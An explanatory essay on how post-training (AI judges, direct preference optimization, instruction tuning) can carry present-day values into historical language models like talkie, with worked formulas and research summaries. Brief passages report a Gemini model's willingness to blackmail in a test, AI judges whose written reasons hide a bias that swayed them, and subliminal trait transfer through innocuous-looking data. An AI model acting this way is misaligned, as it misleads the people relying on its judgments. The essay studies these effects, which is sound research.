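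The developers concede that feedback from an AI judge gives talkie anachronistic habits, such as the listicles of the earlier version. They do not explain why the judge would have encouraged lists, but known biases in judge models may explain it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), a comparison of different kinds of automatic judge, cites earlier findings that language models acting as judges favour longer answers and are swayed by rich formatting. Talkie would not have needed to learn lists from a modern model, because nineteenth-century household manuals are full of them. The judge only had to make talkie use them more often, and it could make talkie express an occasional opinion more often in the same way.

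### Direct preference optimization

The method starts from the assumption that each answer y to a request x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the judge takes it to be. The judge need not state this number. It compares two answers, and the probability that it picks the first depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap)).

With no gap, the judge picks each answer half the time. With a gap of 1, it picks the better one 73 per cent of the time.

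Older methods train a separate reward model, a language model altered to output such a number, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Direct preference optimization skips the separate model and trains on the comparisons themselves. For each pair, with y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the other, it lowers

−log σ( β · [ log π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x) ] ).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy from before preference tuning gives to it. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The quantity falls when the ratio π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x) rises for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. "Online" means that the pairs come from the current model, so the judge rates new answers throughout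 training.

The method aims at a particular compromise. It seeks the model with the highest average reward, minus β times a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they separate. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution in a few lines. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives log π = log π_ref + r/β + a constant, and taking exponentials gives

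π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

The symbol π* stands for the ideal tuned model, and ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to one. The ideal model keeps the old probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A small β makes the factor steep, and a large β keeps the model close to where it started. For two kinds of answer, the rescaling cancels out:

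odds after tuning = odds before tuning × exp(reward gap ÷ β).

### How a small preference becomes a large shift

In an invented example, users ask a historical model whether one nation may rightly rule another without its consent. Before preference tuning, 10 per cent of its answers oppose such rule and 90 per cent defend it. The judge gives opposing answers a reward 1 higher than defending answers, and the developer sets β to 0.25.

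The odds of an opposing answer start at 1 to 9. Tuning multiplies them by exp(1 ÷ 0.25) = exp(4), or about 55, which brings them to about 6 to 1. About 86 per cent of answers now oppose empire, even though the judge has only a moderate preference and would still pick the defence of empire more than one time in four in a direct comparison.

The size of the shift depends heavily on β, as the same calculation shows for other values of β. Each cell gives the share of opposing answers after ideal tuning, when the starting share is 10 per cent.

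| How often the judge picks the opposing answer | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 12 | 20 | 45 |
| 60 per cent | 14 | 36 | 86 |
| 73 per cent | 23 | 86 | over 99 |

At β = 0.1, a common setting, a judge that leans only 60 to 40 has the same effect as the judge in the first example. Such a slight lean would be hard to notice by reading the judge's decisions. These figures only illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for talkie, because Levine and colleagues do not give talkie's β in their announcement and nobody has measured the reward gap for this kind of question.

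The model in this example doesn't have to learn a new idea to sound modern, because reweighting the views it has already learned is enough. When the United States annexed the Philippines after 1898, American anti-imperialists argued at length that governments need the consent of the governed. Every sentence of an answer opposing annexation could have a precedent in their pamphlets. The tuned model would still sound like a chatbot of the 2020s, because it would give the anti-imperialists' answer nearly every time.

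Introducing a new view is harder. The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so a view with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. In practice, language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, but the judge can only reward answers the model produces during tuning. Suppose one answer in a million says the law should let two men marry, a proposal that is very hard to find in English print before 1931. With 20,000 requests and four answers to each, the judge scores 80,000 answers, most likely none of which will contain that view. A view held in 10 per cent of answers would appear at least once in about a third of the groups of four.

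Online training may weaken the barrier. The current model generates the candidate answers in each round, so if the judge rewards mild tolerance early on, later rounds start from a more tolerant model and give the judge more strongly tolerant answers to choose from. The model could gradually come to express views it would not have produced at the start. Nobody has tested this on a historical model.

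Talkie's conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 could have introduced new views more directly. If talkie was trained to predict Claude's turns, it learned from a modern model's words. If it was trained to predict only its own turns, as is more usual, it learned from a selection of its own replies, though each responded to something Claude had raised. The announcement doesn't specify which turns talkie was trained to predict or who selected the replies.

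If Claude's words did count, discarding the worse conversations would have been weak protection. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied why removing bad examples from instruction data so often fails to remove the bad behaviour. They examined traits of an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. Both came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of requests, replacing the answers with another teacher's removed the trait, but dropping the requests did not. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports a related effect with opinions, in which ordinary-looking text passed a liking for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, Stalin or Ronald Reagan from one family of models to another. The second study deliberately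 transmitted attitudes, and both used modern models, so they show that traits can pass between models through training text, but not how much passed from Claude to talkie.

### Where real training departs from the formula

A preference learned on one subject can spread to others, as it can in instruction tuning, but the formula can't be used to calculate that spread because it treats each request separately. Talkie's artificial requests were mostly about skills such as summarising, and few may have touched on empire or marriage. But if the judge kept rewarding an even-handed tone in summaries, talkie may have become more even-handed about empire too.

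Training also stops before it reaches the ideal, which usually makes the shift smaller than the table suggests. Direct preference optimization can also depart from the ideal because its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers. Training can therefore make both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to answers that the judge never compared, so a view that appeared in none of the samples can become more likely even though the judge could not reward it.

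Real training can remove more variety than the ideal solution would. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the case in which an answer either passes or fails. The ideal model would keep all the variety of the original among its passing answers. But a real model may be unable to represent that distribution, and when β is small, training tends to settle on a few passing answers and drop the rest. The paper offers this as a qualitative prediction. If it carries over to graded judgements, the 14 per cent of answers that still defended empire in the example could vanish, and the opposing answers could shrink to one stock formulation. For a historian who wants the range of opinion in a period, that loss would be worse than the change in the average.

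One measurement gives a rough idea of how much post-training changed talkie. On the event descriptions that Luo and colleagues also used for TypewriterLM, talkie's base version scored 1.138 bits per byte and its conversational version 1.320, about 16 per cent worse. GPT-1900 got only 6 per cent worse after its tuning. These figures don't measure values, and talkie's reflect all of its post-training rather than preference tuning alone, but they show that the tuning changed a good deal besides manners.

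### Does a judge of instruction-following also reward values?

Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to improve talkie's instruction following, and they report only its ratings of that quality. This narrow focus seems like a safeguard against value contamination, since there is no obvious reason for a letter's views on India to affect a judgment of whether it has the requested three paragraphs.

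The problem arises when two answers follow the instruction equally well. Suppose the request is to explain in one paragraph whether India should govern itself. One answer states flatly that its people are unfit to do so, and another weighs the claims of the Indian National Congress against those of the government. Both are single paragraphs on the right subject, so both follow the instruction, but the judge still has to choose one. Whatever decides the choice becomes part of the reward. It might be fuller reasoning, a milder tone, or an aversion to racial generalities. If the same consideration decides most ties, it acts as a steady reward gap, and the table shows the effect such a gap can have.

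Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, showed that irrelevant information still influences judges given narrow instructions. They had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash choose the better of two answers to everyday questions, considering correctness and clarity. They added a made-up date to each answer, either 1950 or 2025, then swapped the dates to see whether the choice changed. GPT-4o picked the first answer 72 per cent of the time when it had the newer date and 42 per cent when the same text had the older one. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 points. With short stories in place of answers, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 16 points and Gemini's by 4, though with only 100 pairs the 4-point shift could be chance. The judges' written reasons cited clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned the date.

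*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found the same bias towards newer dates in all of them. It was strongest in Claude 3 Haiku, a small and now old Anthropic model, whose choices between stories shifted by 71 points. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates when judging factual answers, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. A developer would therefore learn little about a judge's bias by reading its explanations.

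These experiments tested date labels, and a 2025 label is a reasonable hint that a factual answer is up to date. They did not test whether judges give lower scores to the moral views of 1950 or to prose that reads as old. They also used older judges than the ones that tuned talkie. The experiments are still relevant because they showed that judges instructed to consider correctness and clarity were also influenced by other things.

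Evidence about political content comes mostly from studies of reward models and chatbots. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) gave several open reward models pairs of statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. The models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the larger models did so more strongly, though the models also differed in training data and method. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews studies of how chatbots answer political questions and concludes that most leading models lean mildly to strongly left, with some variation by topic. These studies use "left" in its present-day sense, which maps poorly onto disputes of 1913 over tariffs or Home Rule. The direction of a modern judge's bias is easier to guess on empire, race and the position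 of women, since present-day opinion across most of the spectrum rejects what many writers of the time took for granted.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It used a Claude model as the judge to study whether models treat two countries differently in otherwise identical conflicts. The researchers hid the countries' names to check the judge itself for favouritism, and the scores hardly changed. A second judge from a different company ranked the models consistently with Claude, and human annotators agreed with Claude reasonably well. However, the judge scored five separate qualities and had to support each score with quotations, which may leave less room for its tastes to break ties than a general request to rate an answer would. The name-hiding check also tested for leanings towards countries, so it has little bearing on whether a judge favours one moral position over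 another.

### When judge and pupil are related

Judges also tend to favour models trained on their answers, which is indirect evidence that comparisons alone can pass on a judge's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had different modern models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, write answers to 30,000 requests. They trained a separate copy of a small base model on each set of answers, then asked each large model to compare these "students". Their leakage score measures how far a judge's rating of its own student exceeds the average of that rating and the rival judge's rating of the same student. The score averaged 23.6 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini with a Mistral student, but was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the pair of judges.

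The researchers then repeated the experiment with direct preference optimization, so the large models only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing examples for the students. The score fell to 5.2 per cent. Some of each judge's preferences apparently passed to its student through choices alone, but much less than through written examples. This fits the distinction between reweighting and introduction, though the result comes from one pair of judges and one small student model.

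Li and colleagues traced much of the favouritism to surface features. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, one pair's score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. They also found more favouritism on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, and more towards the smallest students. Historical models are small and weak, and questions of value are subjective, so talkie's tuning met both conditions. But the score only measures which model wins a comparison, so it could rise even if a student picked up its judge's sentence rhythms and none of its opinions.

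Li and colleagues also tried to correct the favouritism, using pairs of answers that people had already judged. Prompting the judge to avoid it barely changed the error, which was 17.8 without the prompt and 18.3 with it. Adjusting the scores afterwards, using a separate set of examples, reduced the error to 7.3. For a historical model, this suggests that developers should measure a judge's lean on paired answers and correct for it, since telling the judge to ignore the politics of an answer may achieve very little.

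### Could a historical model be the judge?

Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own historical base models as judges, so that all of post-training relies only on material from the period. A judge trained only on text from 1930 or earlier would not have learned to prefer listicles, and it could not reward an answer for agreeing with the opinions of 2026.

Research on reward models supports the idea that such a judge would keep period values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The researchers had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and liberty, such as "Freedom", while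 those built on Gemma favoured words about human ties, such as "Love". The researchers found the same difference in the underlying pretrained models. They then trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical preference data. The gap narrowed early on but then stopped closing, and reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. In reward models built on a third family, Qwen, a gap remained even then.

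If values from pretraining survive that much training, a judge built on talkie's base model would probably make judgments similar to those in its sources. But the developers would have to teach the base model to judge, and the same result suggests that if they used modern preference data, each additional comparison would erode the values they wanted to keep.

A historical judge would also need to be competent enough to compare two answers to a request, identify which one did what was asked, and make the same choice when their order is reversed. Underwood and colleagues found that talkie's conversational version struggled even with questions that ask for a missing passage, on which recent reasoning models score above 90 per cent. A judge that barely beats chance gives a very weak signal about quality. Developers can average out random errors by collecting more comparisons, but a consistent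 bias toward the first or longer answer would remain and could outweigh the signal. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, and estimated that they could gather enough old text for one comparable to the original ChatGPT. It is not yet known whether a model at that level could judge well enough. Developers could test this with little effort by giving it pairs in which one answer plainly ignores the request and counting how often it picks the other.

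A judge from the period would also reweight opinions. Suppose the developers avoid teaching the base model to judge and instead measure an answer's quality by the probability the base model gives it. If the reward is the logarithm of that probability and β is 1, the ideal formula multiplies the old odds by the base model's odds. An opinion that starts at 1 to 9 in both ends at 1 to 81, so its share falls from 10 per cent to just over 1. Anti-imperialist views would almost disappear from the model's answers because most of what was printed disagreed with them. This would not count as value contamination, since no present-day preference is involved, but the tuned model would misrepresent its sources as badly as the one that condemns empire 86 per cent of the time.

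Replacing the judge with a model built from the student's own base model would still leave other modern choices in place, including the artificial requests and the conversations with Claude Opus. The developers also could no longer trust the judge's ratings as a sign of progress, because Li and colleagues found leakage scores of around 20 per cent when one model descended from another. They would need an outside model to measure progress, which could safely be modern as long as its scores were never used in training.

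Until a capable historical judge exists, developers could sort candidate answers to contested questions by stance and ask a modern judge to compare only answers that take the same side. For example, it would choose the clearer of two defences of empire, or the clearer of two attacks on it. Training would then no longer directly reward one side over the other, and this would take much less effort than building a new judge. However, the judge's preferences on other subjects could still influence the model's answers to these questions, and sorting the answers would require a classifier that understands period arguments.

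## What do experiments on modern models show about where values are set?

Researchers have tracked how modern models' opinions change from one stage of post-training to the next, but they have not yet done this with a historical model. In the experiments on modern models, instruction tuning shifted the models' stances early and often by a large amount, even when the examples were meant only to teach general helpfulness. Preference tuning had its largest effects when the preferred and rejected answers took opposite sides.

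### When stances move

*Value Drifts* followed four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers collected 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities to measure the model's position. In a sample of 100 answers, GPT-4o's labels agreed with human judgement.

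The researchers instruction-tuned models on two popular datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic requests and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca left that model's neutral share almost unchanged and raised its supportive share by 15 points. The researchers suggest that the model picked up its caution from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat, and that answers in synthetic datasets like Alpaca tend to be over-agreeable.

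Neither dataset was designed to teach opinions about immigration, so the result strengthens the concern about Mr. Chatterbox and GPT-1900, which were tuned on example answers that modern models wrote freely. The shift also came early in tuning, which suggests that light tuning may offer limited protection. However, the researchers saved the WildChat models only every 500 updates, so they could not see what happens in a run as short as the 44 updates used to tune the filtered version of GPT-1900.

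They then applied three preference-tuning methods, using standard preference datasets, and concluded that this stage caused little or no drift. Their figures vary more than that conclusion suggests. Direct preference optimization lowered the neutral share on abortion by 13 points. On climate change, a variant called SimPO raised support by 27 points, and an older method with a separate reward model raised it by 20. These shifts are smaller than the largest ones from instruction tuning, but they would matter to anyone simulating a survey.

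The researchers attributed the generally weak effect to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers often differed in style or tone but took the same stance. To test this, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they always marked the supportive answer as preferred, direct preference optimization raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. When they reversed the labels, opposition grew but did not become the usual stance, because it had been rare after instruction tuning. The reweighting formula predicts roughly this result, since the same push has less effect on a view that starts with a small share.

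Another result seems to contradict the formula. Under direct preference optimization, a smaller β produced less drift, whereas the formula implies that a smaller β lets a model move further from its starting point. The method with a separate reward model matched the formula. The difference may be because β also scales the size of each update in direct preference optimization, so a run of fixed length may stop well short of the ideal solution. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of a shift than to its size.

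These results suggest checking how often talkie's candidate answers differed in stance. Two summaries of the same document seldom differ in this way, so preference tuning on tasks like summarization may have had little direct effect on talkie's opinions.

In measurements on Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model with published training data, preference tuning played a larger role. Researchers ranked 265 values at every training stage, using 43,960 requests that each set two values against each other. The ranking changed most during conversational instruction tuning and preference tuning, and much less during later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Instruction tuning, which included explicit safety examples, moved cautious values up the ranking, and preference tuning moved them down again.

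The researchers also tried to predict such changes from the training data alone. They ranked the values by how far the training examples pointed, on average, in each value's direction in the model's internal representation, then compared this ranking with the changes they later observed. Predictions were usually better than chance, even from 1 per cent of the data, but much of their success came from a single trait, the model's readiness to refuse requests. In one failed prediction, the preferred answer in each comparison was the more cautious one, yet the tuned model became less cautious. Even the preferred answers were less cautious than what the model would have written itself. A developer who tunes a historical model on ready-made comparisons could mispredict the effect in the same way by checking only which answer was preferred. Talkie largely avoids this problem because it wrote its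 own candidate answers.

### Moral distinctions in the base model

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines models' internal activity as well as their answers. It compares each of seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with its instruction-tuned version. It uses moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

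A model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. For each foundation, the researchers averaged the activations for about 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for contrasting ones. The difference defines a direction in the model's internal space. They then checked whether, for example, Reddit posts that people had labelled as about loyalty lay further along the loyalty direction than comparison texts did.

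All five directions separated the texts in every base model, by 0.16 to 0.71 of the scores' standard deviation, so the two groups overlapped heavily in the weakest cases. Post-training changed the separations differently in each model family. The separation increased by 0.35 for care in the smaller Llama model and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral, but it decreased for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. In the largest Llama model, no separation changed by more than 0.14. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training selectively rewires moral structure that pretraining has built.

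They also tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding them to a model's activations while it answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added. After tuning, the smaller Llama model responded more than three times as strongly as its base version, and Mistral about twenty times as strongly. The tuned Qwen models responded between half and a quarter as strongly as their base versions.

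The separation scores measure how clearly a model distinguishes moral subjects, not what stance it takes on them. A model that represents authority distinctly could write about it with reverence or resentment. A historical base model presumably has some comparable structure, because the sermons and newspapers of 1900 discussed duty, purity and loyalty at length, but recent scenarios and Reddit posts might be poor material for finding it.

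### Losing access to the other side

When a chatbot sounds too modern, a historian might ask it to answer as an anti-suffragist of 1910. Experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) suggest that post-training can make such requests fail. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The questions covered six value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each side. They excluded all questions about work and family from training to see whether the effects spread to new subjects.

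When the models were trained with the favoured options as correct answers, they soon chose that side on nearly all unseen questions, including those about work and family. They also moved towards it when answering in their own words. The researchers call this default collapse.

They then instructed the models to answer according to the opposite principle. The original models had followed such instructions well, but the trained ones followed them less and less as training continued. The same happened under direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, and the models lost more of this ability when the developers allowed them to move further from their starting point.

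Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which option expressed the other side. The researchers gave the most heavily trained Llama models a little extra training on identification alone. Their ability to identify both sides and to follow either on request rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, while their defaults mostly stayed the same. The prompts for identifying a side and for following one had similar wording, which may explain part of the recovery. Even so, the quick recovery suggests that the earlier training had suppressed the opposing view without erasing it.

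If a tuned model fails to produce a view when asked, a historian could therefore wrongly conclude that the view was missing from the sources. The training signal in these experiments was far more one-sided than anything the makers of historical models have described, so historical models have probably lost much less. But the result shows that prompting a tuned model for the opposite view is an unreliable test of what its base model learned.

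Dierking and colleagues also propose a remedy, in which the developer sets a target for how often each view should appear and training penalises departures from it. If p is the share a view would have after ordinary reward training, and q is its target share, the ideal solution is

new share ∝ p^(1−α) × q^α,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the target counts. In the earlier invented example about empire, preference tuning raised the share of opposing answers from 10 to 86 per cent. With the original 10 per cent as the target and α at 0.5, the share would come out at about 45 per cent. With α at 1, it would return to 10.

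The correction changes only how often each view appears. Among answers defending empire, the ratio of clear to confused ones would stay as reward training had set it. In a preliminary test on Llama, the method moved the mix of stances on one dimension closer to its target while training raised the reward on another dimension. A developer would need a reliable estimate of the base model's own mix before using the method on a historical model.

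### Can neutral material carry an opinion?

Most of these training sets contained some value-laden material. It would be more worrying if a modern rater or teacher could pass on their outlook through examples that express no opinion.

One experiment looked for this in preference data from raters in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. Researchers took about 600 preference pairs from each country, all from conversations about neutral tasks, and tuned a separate copy of a very small Qwen model (half a billion parameters) on each set. They then compared the copies' answers with national survey results in GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection of 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys.

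On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American copy matched American opinion 0.022 better than it matched the average of the other three countries. The British copy's advantage was 0.021, while the Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries slightly worse than the average of the other three. None of these differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. All four copies matched American and British opinion best, which probably reflects the original model.

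This is mildly reassuring, but the test could easily have missed a weak effect. The raters also all lived at the same time, so on many questions they probably differed less from each other than from a writer of 1913.

Text written by another model may transmit values more effectively. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with which Cloud and colleagues introduced "subliminal learning" in 2025. They told a teacher model to love cats, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A program removed any output containing anything except numbers and separators. After training on the remaining lists, a student model sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal.

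In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, this largely required the teacher and student to start from the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the mathematical argument for why. If both models start from the same parameters, then under suitable conditions a training step that makes the student imitate the teacher's output also moves the student's parameters in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change. The student can therefore acquire the preference while learning to imitate the numbers. If the two start from different parameters, the student may learn to imitate the numbers through changes unrelated to cats.

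A historical model and a present-day Claude or GPT model have different parameters and were pretrained on different text, so this argument gives no reason to expect hidden transfer between them. Later experiments gave mixed results on how strict the condition is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student got better at counting letters after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated requests, but a Nemotron student did not. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a small effect across families. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats, a Llama student named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, up from none, compared with 57 to 80 per cent for a Qwen student.

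Tang and colleagues tested the condition most systematically, using small base models that differed in known ways. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and measured the typical increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
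| Pythia models with the same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All four rows show more transfer than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared starting point. But without one, transfer was usually rare and weak, and the strongest cases in Pythia often followed training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

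The effect can be fragile even between identical models. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when training updated all of a model's parameters instead of a small add-on, and that it usually faded when the opening instructions differed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues did get the effect when updating all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model.

The hidden channel between a modern teacher and a historical student is therefore probably weak. Ordinary prose is a greater risk. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text, and *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports the same result. Prose can convey an attitude through emphasis and word choice, and a student can learn from these whatever its starting parameters.

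A shared starting point could matter more when one historical model is trained on another's output. For example, TypewriterLM's question generator was trained on questions written by Claude, and it started from the same base model as the finished chatbot. But chatbots are usually trained to predict only the answers, so the chatbot would not learn to predict the generator's questions the way Cloud and colleagues' student models learned to predict a teacher model's number lists.

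### Changing a model's apparent era

Further training can also change the period a model seems to come from. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) tuned three modern chat models on 593 bestselling novels, with a separate copy for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. Each copy completed a set of sentences fifty times. One sentence introduced the CEO of a company for the model to describe, and GPT-4 labelled the person described as a man or a woman.

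Llama 3 made the CEO a woman in 8 per cent of completions after training on novels from the 1950s, and in 22 per cent after training on novels from the 2010s. In completions about someone defacing a monument, the share in which the culprit was a Muslim rose from 22 to 48 per cent. Each figure comes from fifty completions, so the first difference is only four answers against eleven and could be partly luck, but the second is too large to dismiss as luck.

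Madhusudan and colleagues attribute these patterns mainly to the books, because the three models gave similar answers after tuning. Some of their results suggest that the models' earlier training also mattered. After tuning on the 1950s novels, Llama made a mathematician Black in 28 per cent of completions and white in only 20 per cent, which seems unlikely to reflect that decade's bestsellers. Llama, a modern chat model, may already have tended to write varied casts of characters, and the novels may have only partly displaced that tendency. If all three models had similar post-training, that would also help explain why their answers agreed.

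So a few dozen novels may be enough to change a model's associations without removing what it learned before. A historical model tuned on a modest amount of modern text could likewise end up with a mixture of historical and modern associations.

Training text can evoke an era without describing its society. In a 2025 experiment on "weird generalization" by Betley and colleagues, a modern model trained on outdated names for birds behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century (cited in Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*).

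Ye and colleagues built an automated search for more datasets with unexpected effects. It generated sets of about 150 requests and answers, trained a small Qwen model on them, and favoured sets that changed the model's behaviour while still looking like ordinary tuning data. The search produced 6,575 sets for eight target behaviours, including a nineteenth-century persona. Of the sets that induced the persona in the small Qwen model, 85 per cent also induced it in all five other models tested.

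Reading the data was a poor way to predict its effects. When 21 machine-learning researchers examined some of the datasets, they correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset induced in 63 per cent of cases; guessing would give 50 per cent. A frontier model scored 86 per cent. Many of the effects were modest, however, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. Because they deliberately searched for such datasets, the number they collected doesn't indicate how often one arises by accident.

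These results make it more plausible that etiquette manuals gave talkie a persona from about 1860, as Breen suspected. Talkie's corpus included plenty of text from that time, so a small amount of old-fashioned instruction data could have made an existing persona more prominent. Giving a historical model a present-day persona this way would be harder. Modern models have read nineteenth-century books and a great deal about the nineteenth century, but a model with a 1913 cutoff should have read nothing from the 2020s, and innocuous training data cannot evoke a persona that the model never learned.

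### How far the findings carry over

The same difference limits how far all these results apply to historical models. The modern base models had already learned many present-day opinions, and post-training could work by selecting among them. For instance, Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included many even-handed discussions of immigration before WildChat made the model more neutral on the subject. A historical base model should have learned few distinctively present-day opinions, apart from any that leaked into its training data.

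The findings probably apply best to opinions that a substantial minority held before the cutoff, such as pacifism. Tuning could make these a historical model's usual answers, much as it did with views on immigration in Llama. The speed of the shifts in *Value Drifts* is weak evidence of how long tuning would take to introduce opinions that nobody had printed before the cutoff.

It is also hard to predict how a shift on one subject would spread to others. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, a preference for individualism spread to questions about work and family that the models had not seen in training, perhaps because the models had learned from modern text which opinions tend to go together. Opinions grouped differently in 1900. Some campaigners for women's suffrage were ardent imperialists, and eugenics had many supporters among progressive reformers. Tuning a historical model to favour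 women's careers might therefore also make it more favourable to eugenics. That would be value contamination too, though few readers would recognise it as a modern influence.

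## Why can a model pass tests for leaked facts and still carry modern values?

Developers of historical models check whether text from after the cutoff has leaked into the training data, and the better models do well on these checks. But the checks test for later facts and words. A model can express a modern judgement about empire or divorce without using either, so it can pass every check even if post-training has changed the values it expresses.

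### Searching the corpus for later words

The first check happens before training, when a program discards documents that seem to postdate the cutoff. For talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that examines each document's n-grams, or runs of a few consecutive words. A classifier of this kind learns which runs are typical of later writing, such as "the Second World War", and flags documents that contain enough of them. Some later documents still got through, and the finished model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

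*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes such a search more fully. Kocur trained three small base models on a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918. A strong marker such as "gestapo" was enough to exclude a document. A weaker one such as "komputer" counted only if at least half of certain word endings in the document had the spelling that became standard after 1918. Kocur also read candidate markers in context and dropped several that were older than they look. "Stalin", for instance, was a surname in the press of 1914. Dates were unreliable too. Machine transcription had turned 1289 into 1989 in one encyclopedia, and a loan of 1908 ran until 1968.

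The word search and some related checks removed 3,733 documents, about 2.5 per cent of the text. The number of documents containing "hitler" fell from 331 to zero. But after training, Kocur checked one library's records and found that 90 of the remaining documents were certainly later than the cutoff, including 11 volumes of a late-1930s Polish translation of Proust. Kocur concedes that later text can pass the word search if it avoids modern vocabulary and doesn't mention its own date, and a 1950s sermon on marriage could easily do both.

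### Measuring surprise at later events

Once a model exists, researchers can test it directly by measuring how improbable it finds a description of an event. The usual unit is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −Σ ln P(token) ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes).

The sum runs over the tokens of the description, and P(token) is the probability the model assigned to each token given the text before it. Dividing by ln 2 converts the total into bits, where each bit is one halving of the probability. Dividing by the number of bytes makes the scores comparable between models that tokenize text differently.

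Levine and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprise increased after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues built a larger set of tests around HISTORY-EVENT, a collection of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 taken from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie's base version averaged 1.138 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.605 on later ones. For a 100-byte description, that difference is equivalent to halving the probability about 47 more times. A modern Llama model's surprise did not rise in this way and was, if anything, slightly lower for recent events.

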